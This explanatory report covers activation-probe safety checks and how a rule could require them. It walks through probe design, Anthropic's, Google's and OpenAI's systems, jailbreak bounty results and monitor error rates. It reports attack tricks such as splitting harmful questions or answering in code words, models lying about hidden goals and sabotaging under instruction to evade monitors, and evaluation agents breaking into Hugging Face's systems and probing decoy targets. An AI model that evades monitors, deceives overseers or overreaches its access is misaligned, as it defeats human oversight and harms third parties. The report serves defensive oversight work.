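# Enforcing internal-state safety checks in closed-API, on-device and open-weight AI models

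## What an internal-state check is and who can run it

An internal-state check is a safety check that runs alongside a language model and takes as input the numbers the model computes while processing text. When those numbers match a pattern linked to harm, such as a request for help breaking into a computer network, the check raises an alarm or blocks the output. Google runs such checks on its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

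A government, a standards body or a large customer might want to require such a check of everyone who offers or uses a capable model. Whether this requirement can work depends mostly on where the model runs, because the numbers exist only on the machine that does the computing. Only someone who controls that machine's software can read them.

### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers according to its weights and passes the result to the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between a network's simple processing units. Training adjusts these strengths over a huge number of examples to improve the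 model's outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed and are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

One run of this computation over an input is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The numbers that the layers produce along the way are called activations. At each layer, every token has its own activation vector, h, whose length is the model's width (8,192 in the example below). Unlike the weights, which are the same for every user, activations change with every text and are lost once the reply is complete unless the software saves them.

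### The linear probe and its cost

Most internal-state checks use a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a score. To build one, developers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the language model, save the activations at a chosen layer (Kramár and colleagues take one from the middle of the model) and fit the classifier to the labels. The language model itself does not change. The simplest version is linear:

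s = w · h + b

Here w is a list of learned numbers, one for each entry of h, and b is a learned constant. The dot stands for multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adding up the products. A logistic function then turns the score into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives about 0.95, and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. Because w has one entry for each coordinate of one layer in one model, a different model needs its own probe.

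A text has many tokens but the alarm needs a single number, so the probe also needs a rule for pooling across tokens. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activation vectors over all tokens and score the average, which for a linear probe is equivalent to averaging the scores. Averaging works badly on long inputs. If 20 tokens in a 2,000-token prompt ask for malware and score +8 each, while the other 1,980 score −1, the mean is −0.91, which gives a probability of 0.29, and an alarm set at 0.5 misses the request. Taking the highest score instead catches it, but then one stray token can set off the alarm on a harmless text. Working designs compromise between the two methods. Kramár and colleagues test a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*,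 smooth the scores over a sliding window during training, so that only a consistent run of suspicious tokens counts.

The last step is to compare the pooled probability with a threshold. If the probability is higher, the system refuses, cuts off the reply, logs the exchange, or sends it to a slower but better classifier (a design called a cascade). Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent users.

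The probe adds very little computation. At a width of 8,192, the score takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or some 16,000 operations per token. A forward pass through a model with 70 billion weights takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 140 billion operations per token, so the probe adds about one part in 8.5 million. The probe is the only extra computation because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, the forward pass produces the activations anyway. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network of 256 hidden units would still take only about 4 million operations per token.

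An operator who says that a runtime probe is unaffordable is probably talking about costs other than running the probe itself. Using a second language model to read every exchange can double the cost of serving if it is about as capable as the first, which is why Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade that calls the second model in only 8% of cases. Training probes on very long inputs is also expensive.

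### How it differs from refusal training and text filters

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the weights, so every copy of them includes it, and it needs no added software. But users keep finding wordings that get past it, and Kramár and colleagues judge current training techniques not robust enough to rely on. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the refusals away. An internal-state check is separate software that isn't copied with the weights, so someone has to attach it to each running copy of the model. Clever wording can get past a probe too. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

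Text filters read the prompt, the reply or both. They need nothing from inside the model, so the customer or another company can run one on a separate machine. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a paper on detecting shifts in a model's persona, states that users of proprietary models have no weights and must work from text, while model trainers and organisations that host their own models can use activations.

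There are reasons to want the activations all the same. In 2024 *Activation Monitoring* reported that simple probes matched strong text classifiers in accuracy and that the two made uncorrelated errors, so that each can catch some of what the other misses. A sharper demonstration comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, who compared two versions of a model that both deny having the same hidden goal. For one version the denial is true and for the other it is a lie. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a text filter has nothing to go on. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one; guessing gives 50%.)

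### What probes can detect

The best-developed probes are built to detect harmful content or misuse. Kramár and colleagues focus on requests for help with cyberattacks, Cunningham and colleagues on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Oldfield and colleagues on harmful prompts in general.

Hollinsworth and colleagues extended this work to lying and sabotage. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has a harmless main task and secret instructions to do something else as well. After each action, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers yes and no. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that used only the agent's actions.

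This is the strongest result so far beyond harmful content, but the probes detect only what the researchers call knowing falsehoods, which are statements that contradict clear evidence in the context or what the model answers when nothing pushes it to lie. The definition excludes misleading but true statements and deceptive intent. One test model had learned to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of those denials. When the system prompt marked the user as a free customer, which switched the steering off, it flagged 2% of the denials. A check may therefore find nothing if it runs while the harmful behaviour is inactive.

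Other results are less encouraging. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that score almost perfectly on benchmarks but fail on different kinds of input. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught only 18.9% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The evidence is much weaker for plans. A check on plans would aim to catch a model that is working towards a harmful goal before it acts, but the research to date is largely about rhymes and grammatical articles. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a strict test for planning, in which an internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word and must also shape the words leading up to it. The paper reports a case in Qwen-3 14B, an open-weight model. Given the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has active features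 for "accountant" that make it write "an" instead of "a", and suppressing such features made the right article less likely. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often chose a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

Implicit planning appears in more than one model family. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open-weight models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work that found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though only over a single line of text.

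*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) also shows that a probe can read information that the model is not using at that point. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on the activations at the end of a couplet's first line to predict the rhyme word that would end the second, about eight tokens later. The probes did well, especially in larger models. Ma and Rui then swapped in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the output followed the new rhyme in 63% of trials at the most effective layer, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the swap had almost no effect. Such a probe could perhaps still serve as an alarm, since an alarm needs a signal that accompanies the harm, not necessarily one that causes it. But the probes' range was limited, since in ordinary prose they predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than a guess from word frequencies.

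Evidence on search, meaning working through alternatives before choosing one, comes from even simpler settings. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites internal circuits for tasks such as finding a path through a tree. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of small models, every method that operated on the main stream of activations failed for planning but succeeded for recalling facts. A rule requiring operators to detect "harmful plans" would currently require a measurement that none of this work shows how to make in a deployed model.

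### Four kinds of operator

The operator is whoever runs the process that performs the forward pass. Most current use falls into four situations, and one model can be in several of them at once. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights may also sell access to the model from its own servers.

When a developer serves a model through **its own API**, the weights stay on servers it controls and every request passes through them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that such providers can enforce consistent settings and monitor use, even if they see little of what customers do with the output. They can also update a check for all users at once.

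**A third-party host of open weights.** A cloud company that downloads published weights and sells access to the model has the same technical means to run a check, because it performs the forward pass. A business that runs open weights in its own data centre can do the same. The developer does not perform the forward pass in these cases, and after release it cannot see how others use the model. A site that only stores the files can take a model down, as Bengio and colleagues observe of Hugging Face and GitHub, but it cannot run a check, because storing or downloading a file involves no forward pass and so produces no internal states to check.

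A phone maker may ship a model as part of the operating system and lock the device so that only approved software can run the model. The user has the hardware, but the maker decides what code performs the forward pass and can build a check into it. As long as the lock holds, the maker is the party that a drafter's rules should address.

On **a machine the user fully controls**, the user downloads the weights and chooses the software that runs them. Tse and colleagues point out that an API provider can add watermarks in the software around the model, but a local user can leave them out. The user can likewise avoid a probe simply by not installing it. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall weights after release. The size of the largest open models limits misuse somewhat, because running them takes substantial hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse at the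 frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

An obligation to run an internal-state check works only if it binds the operator, meaning whoever runs the model, and someone can verify that the operator complied. A law requiring a developer to keep monitoring a model after publishing its weights fails the first condition, because the developer does not run the forward passes on other people's machines and cannot comply there. A law requiring every private user to run a probe at home binds the operators, but no one can see whether they comply. When a developer serves a model through its own API, the obligation binds the operator, but compliance is hard to prove because, when no alarm fires, the customer receives the same reply whether or not the probe ran.

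## How closed-API providers run internal-state checks

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each described an internal-state check for models they run on their own servers. Anthropic gives the fullest account of a complete system, including refusal rates on live traffic and the results of a long campaign of attacks. Google explains in detail why its early probes failed. OpenAI has published less about its classifiers, but it runs them on its own training and testing as well as on customers' conversations.

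### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic guards its Claude models with filters called Constitutional Classifiers. It trains them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation. Some split a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces and had the model put them back together. Others had the model answer in code words, so that the reply looked harmless without the prompt. These tricks also make the model perform worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one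 trick and 49% with another. This gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find tricks that weaken the model less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, a language model that evaluates the reply together with the prompt while the reply is still being written. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, and much of the later work went into reducing that computation.

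The resulting production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works like this:

1. For each token, the software takes Sonnet's activations and computes a probe score. The researchers' default probe uses every layer, joined into one long vector, because probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.
2. The software updates a running average of the scores, which requires it to store only one number between tokens.
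3. If the average stays below a threshold, the reply continues and no other classifier runs. About 94.5% of traffic ends here.
4. If the average exceeds the threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier and refuses if the result is too high.

With a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4, the combined score is −0.7. If the final threshold were zero, the reply would continue. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a high probe score, which matters because the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the language-model classifiers did. Combining the scores also catches more attacks, because the probe and classifier tend to make different errors. But the classifier can't catch an attack in an exchange that the probe never escalates.

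#### Smoothing and the weighted loss

Much of the improvement came from two changes to the probe's training. One was to smooth its scores over a sliding window, which worked best at about 16 tokens.

The other change concerns the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Each training exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. The probe, however, has to give a score at every token, including those that come before any harm appears. Cunningham and colleagues weight the penalty at position t by

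w_t = e^(z_t) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_T))

where z_t is the smoothed score at that position and T is the number of positions. High scores get nearly all the weight.

Suppose a harmful exchange has 90 harmless positions that the probe scores at −4, followed by 10 harmful ones that it scores at +3. The probe has separated the two well, but the label marks all 100 positions as harmful, so an ordinary average gives a penalty of 3.6. Training on that average would push up the scores of the harmless opening. Under the weighted loss, those 90 positions together get 0.8% of the weight, and the penalty falls to 0.08.

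In a harmless exchange, the weighting has the opposite effect. One position scoring +3 among 99 scoring −4 carries 92% of the weight, which raises the penalty from 0.05 to 2.8. The larger penalty suits a system that checks replies as they appear, because one false alarm can cut off everything that follows. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attack campaigns, the probe with both changes missed about 1.4% of attacks.

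#### What the numbers compare

Anthropic reports that the new system adds about 1% to computing costs, down from 23.7% for the first version, and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, down from 0.38%. But the paper describes tests of four systems, and these results come from different ones.

| System | Model guarded | Compute relative to the rebuilt earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live queries refused |
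|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.38% refusal rate comes from the original 2025 system. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that design, it refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the improvement in refusals can't be credited to the probe. Both systems in the middle of the table refused fewer queries than the final one. The probe did clearly reduce computation, since the production system needs about an eighth as much as the cascade without the probe.

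The 1% figure is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would presumably be higher for a model that takes less compute to run, because the Haiku-based classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it monitors.

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored live traffic without affecting what customers received. It is the share of all queries that the system would have refused, including correct refusals, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 500 queries per million.

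#### The attack campaign

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack each system and paid up to $35,000 for success. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details from an unguarded model's answer. A strategy succeeded on a question if its answer scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

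Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

This is a good result, but the comparison with the other systems rests on very few discoveries. At the rebuilt earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries happen independently, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The campaigns also differed, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but expert attackers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

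### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes examine only the prompt, so they don't cover a reply that turns harmful after an innocent-looking prompt. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, runs throughout the reply.

Prompts to Gemini can be about a million tokens long, but Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, because the activations for long ones don't fit into the fast memory of the chips used for training. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. To test whether probes trained on short prompts would work on long ones, they hid harmful requests in large amounts of public code, at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block. They also built harmless prompts of similar length from ordinary coding requests.

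The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.13% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and is meant to pick out the important ones better, missed 87.88%.

Learned weights don't solve the problem, as a hypothetical example shows. If 20 harmful tokens each get 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 60% of the weighted average in a 2,000-token prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt, they make up only 0.3%, and the surrounding code obscures their signal.

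Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but any one of a million tokens can then trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues built a family of probes called MultiMax, which add up the highest token score from each of several scoring units (heads). One 20-head version caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

The design the researchers selected applies the attention weights only within ten-token windows and uses the highest window score, so a long prompt can't dilute the signal. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The designs it found resembled MultiMax.

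| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe, short training texts | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, long training texts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 4.76% | 1.72% | 27.61% |
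| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

The selected probe almost matches the expensive training method on long prompts, which was the researchers' goal. The results look much worse in the last column, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story.

An overall score can hide such a weakness. Kramár and colleagues report a combined test error of 2.64% for the selected probe, even though it missed two in five disguised attacks. Their formula gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are very rare among real prompts.

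#### The cascade and its cost

Google's cascade accepts a prompt if its probe score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Only the uncertain cases in between go to a language model, which classifies them according to written instructions. Anthropic's system, by contrast, always consults its second model before refusing.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the reduction in errors. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second model was less cost-effective.

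#### Attackers who adapt

Kramár and colleagues don't claim that any of this stops a determined attacker. Apart from the stories, they tested publicly known jailbreaks, and the selected probe missed 2.41% of those. An attacker who knows about the defence can keep changing a prompt until it works, and they cite researchers who argue that preventing this is extremely hard and may be impossible. Kramár and colleagues present probes as one layer of defence alongside others, such as measures against suspicious accounts.

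The error rates above come from the research test sets and may differ from those of the probes Google runs in its Gemini products.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI calls its internal-state checks activation classifiers. It has described them in two settings that involve different risks: its own research and its service to customers.

#### Monitoring inside the company

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the internal system. Activation classifiers run at every token the model generates. When they flag a concern, the case passes to automated investigators, which use more computation at each stage. The investigators examine the model's tool use, its written reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

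OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the activity seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Close to an hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause, which is a long time if an agent is attacking a network.

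The company requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations if the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026. After concluding on 7 August that the more capable Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI estimates that its whole monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running the model, not updating its weights), though the figure varies widely between workloads. Probes need very little computation, so the investigators presumably account for most of this overhead. Anthropic's 1% figure is for a narrower task, in which the second model checks a small share of conversations for weapons content. A drafter who wants agents monitored over long tasks should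 expect overhead closer to OpenAI's.

#### Monitoring of customers

OpenAI began running activation classifiers on customer traffic in July, with the release of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers for sensitive domains monitor Sol and the cheaper Terra and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is producing it. The security company NeuralTrust says the reply pauses while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that cyber abuse by users is one of the targets.

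With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that the user never asked for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this monitoring covers all customer use of Astra with tools, parallels the internal system and uses significant compute. OpenAI describes it as classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions, which leaves unclear whether the customer version also begins with activations. When the monitoring stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but over the API the task ends.

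OpenAI's tests give some reason to monitor activations. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra was also less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. An activation classifier doesn't depend on what the model writes, but the overview gives no results for activation classifiers in those tests. The August post doesn't give OpenAI's activation classifiers' error rates either, so outsiders can't compare them with Anthropic's or Google's.

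### Where provider control leaves gaps

A provider can check every forward pass on its servers or choose to leave some out. Several kinds of use are likely to fall outside a check that its public documents describe.

#### Customers with different safeguards

Security professionals need help with work that resembles an attack, so providers make exceptions for them. OpenAI's programme for defenders includes an access level called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI notes that its published cyber results for Astra reflect this access, not the default configuration. The Next Web reports that on ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, Sol through Daybreak Blue beat GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model, in the standard setting. Anthropic and Google also keep their most capable cyber configurations behind separate access levels, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

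These exceptions are sensible, since blocking defenders helps attackers. But they mean that a provider may run an activation classifier on a model for most customers but not for those with access to the most dangerous capabilities. *Path to Astra* doesn't list which classifiers change with Daybreak Blue.

Safeguards also differ between models. *GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the exact safeguard configurations vary across the model family. OpenAI treats Sol, Terra and the small, fast Luna as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, but the summary of its system card mentions activation classifiers only for Sol and Terra.

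#### Evaluations with the safeguards off

Developers often switch off their safeguards to test a model, because they learn little from a blocked answer about what the model would have done. OpenAI runs its standard tests for disallowed content with safeguards off.

The risk became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of the testing procedure. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident, though outside parties need not accept that claim.

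A later experiment gives an idea of how common such behaviour was. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and planted decoy targets around them. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, while Astra never did.

A check can sometimes stay on during testing. OpenAI ran some of these experiments with safeguards in observation-only mode, where the classifiers record but don't block anything. Recording alone would not have stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face, but a requirement could allow this mode for evaluations as long as something else, such as a network barrier, keeps the model away from real targets.

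#### Internal use

The Hugging Face agents weren't serving a customer, so a rule about services offered to the public would not have covered them. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and did not cover every run with tools. Its current system is broader, but it is company policy, which OpenAI can change. A rule meant to cover what a model does before release has to explicitly include training, testing and staff use.

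#### Data retention

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or replies. This need not affect a probe, which works without stored text, but it does affect checks that rely on records. OpenAI, for example, has automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that might not be visible in a single one. Without stored conversations, such a system has nothing to compare, and staff can't go back to the conversation that triggered an alarm.

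Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor OpenAI's August post discusses these contracts. A rule could require the provider to keep the score, the time and the action taken without requiring it to keep the customer's text.

#### Customer fine-tuning

Providers also let some customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own data. The provider still runs the fine-tuned model and can attach the same probe, but a probe that worked on the original may give different scores on the new version. The provider would have to retest the probe on each fine-tuned model, and there could be thousands.

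Fine-tuning also gives attackers new options, such as teaching the model to converse in a cipher that text filters can't read. Probes may have an advantage here. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jack Youstra and others on protecting fine-tuning services, which found that probes defend against cipher attacks better than language-model classifiers do. Providers therefore have reason to re-test the probe after fine-tuning and to keep using it on customers who fine-tune.

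#### What customers have to take on trust

Customers of a closed API can't see the activations, the probe's score or the threshold, and they can't tell whether a refusal came from a probe, a text filter or the model's own training. They have to trust that the check exists, covers their account and is currently working. The check can stop working by accident. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that ordinary infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

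Outside scrutiny is useful but limited. Cunningham and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and several outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, attacked versions of the system. The testers could learn how hard the guarded model was to break, but an outsider would need evidence from the provider's own servers to learn whether the probe ran on a particular customer's request.

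## What a requirement must specify

If a rule only requires providers to "run an activation monitor", a monitor that does nothing will satisfy it. A provider could set the threshold so high that no score reaches it, or train the monitor's probe on too few examples. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on between 32 and a million labelled examples. With few labels, the probes did little better than guessing on every size of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. On the smallest model, a probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance.

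Serious activation monitors also vary widely in performance. Google's research probes missed anywhere from 1% to 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. Oldfield and colleagues built a classifier that starts with the linear formula and adds terms for combinations of two activations, then three, and so on. The operator chooses how strong to make it by deciding how many terms to compute. On some models, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% for particular kinds of harmful prompt. If a rule names only the technique, an operator who stops at the first term complies as fully as one who computes them all.

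### What to fix in the text

A drafter has to settle at least five things. The figures in the right-hand column are only illustrations.

| Item | What the drafter must decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What counts as a positive case, with rulings on borderline ones | Working help with building malware, but not general explanations of how malware spreads |
| Traffic | Which models, users and uses the check covers | All prompts and replies, including staff use and evaluations |
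| Performance | The share of harmful cases caught at a stated false-alarm rate | At least 80% caught, with at most 0.1% of harmless conversations flagged |
| Response | What happens after an alarm, and how fast | The reply stops, and a reviewer sees the case within 30 minutes |
| Re-testing | Which changes require a new test | Any change to the model's weights, before it reaches users |

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proposes a longer list of eight items for any claim about a monitor. One that a drafter could easily overlook is the unit over which to count false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks an agent at every step and wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of n steps is

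1 − 0.95^n

which is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. If the errors all fall on the same tasks, the rate per task could be as low as 5%. Test results for single steps can't settle which of these applies, so the rule should state the false-alarm rate per task or per conversation, whichever the alarm interrupts.

Gao's list also includes when the monitor produces its score and which text-based method to compare it with. A score that arrives after an agent has sent an email cannot be used to block that email. The comparison matters because a probe can do well on a test that a simple word-based classifier would also pass.

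The response to an alarm needs its own evidence, because even accurate alarms can lead to bad interventions. Gao cites a 2026 paper by Rakshith Vasudev and others in which a model predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94 but could make the agents less successful when it intervened.

### What AUROC leaves out

Research papers usually summarise a monitor with its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one. In full, with ties counting as half:

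AUROC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

AUROC is calculated without setting a threshold, but a monitor needs one to raise an alarm. Suppose a monitor gives 100 harmful cases a score of 5, 92 harmless cases a score of 1, and another 8 harmless cases a score of 9. Each harmful case outranks 92 of the 100 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.92. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless cases has to set the threshold above 9, and the monitor then misses all 100 harmful cases.

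AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of positive and harmless cases, while an operator with a tight limit on false alarms cares almost entirely about the few harmless cases with the highest scores. A monitor can therefore become more useful to that operator even if its AUROC falls. Gao retrained one monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates, and its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. At a setting meant to allow 10% false alarms, it caught 81.1% of positive cases, up from 77.8%, and raised fewer false alarms. The test was exploratory, and a version aimed at a 5% false-alarm rate did worse than the original monitor.

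### Four tests with locked thresholds

Gao's October 2026 study shows how large the gap can be on real data. For each of four datasets, Gao trained monitors on one group of cases, chose thresholds using a second group, and kept those thresholds fixed for a third. In choosing the thresholds, Gao aimed for 95% confidence that at most 5%, or at most 10%, of harmless cases would set off an alarm.

Two datasets involve single prompts. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor has to recognise high-stakes requests, and in the LASR dataset it has to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, will refuse. The other two involve agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the output of a tool the agent uses, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent operates customer-management software in a browser, and the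 monitor predicts whether the agent will fail at the task.

| Dataset and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting (actual false alarms) | Caught at 10% setting (actual false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text and activations | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| LASR, text and activations | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, last token's activations | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
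| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last token's activations | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% setting and four at its 10% setting. A buyer who chose it for its AUROC would have had no protection at the 5% setting.

Part of this gap comes from how attempts are counted. The 0.922 is for single attempts at a task, but each case groups ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counts as a false alarm for the case, which pushes the threshold up. Gao also recalculated the results with one attempt per case, which left only 14 positive cases. At the 5% setting, a monitor using text and activations caught two of them, and one using text alone caught five.

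The main AgentDojo monitor, which used the last token's activations, had a threshold set to give false alarms in 10% of cases. In testing, it gave them in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%, and the monitor that combined text and activations reached 20%. The test cases contained different tasks from those used to set the threshold. If the two groups had been similar, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. At the 5% setting, all of the main monitor's correct alarms came from tasks in one simulated workplace, Slack. A rule should therefore require test cases that resemble the traffic it covers, and separate results for each main type of use.

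The study doesn't show that activation monitors usually fail. Adding activations to the text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2% on Models Under Pressure and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR. Both agent tests used one layer of one small model, and AgentDojo had only 38 positive cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

### False alarms when harm is rare

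A false-alarm rate that looks low in a test can still produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and screens them with a two-stage cascade. The first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and 95% of harmful ones. Of those flagged, the second stage keeps 1% of the harmless exchanges and 90% of the harmful ones. This leaves about 5,000 false alarms and 86 true ones.

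| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 9,999,900 | 100 |
| Flagged by stage one | 499,995 | 95 |
| Kept by stage two | about 5,000 | about 86 |

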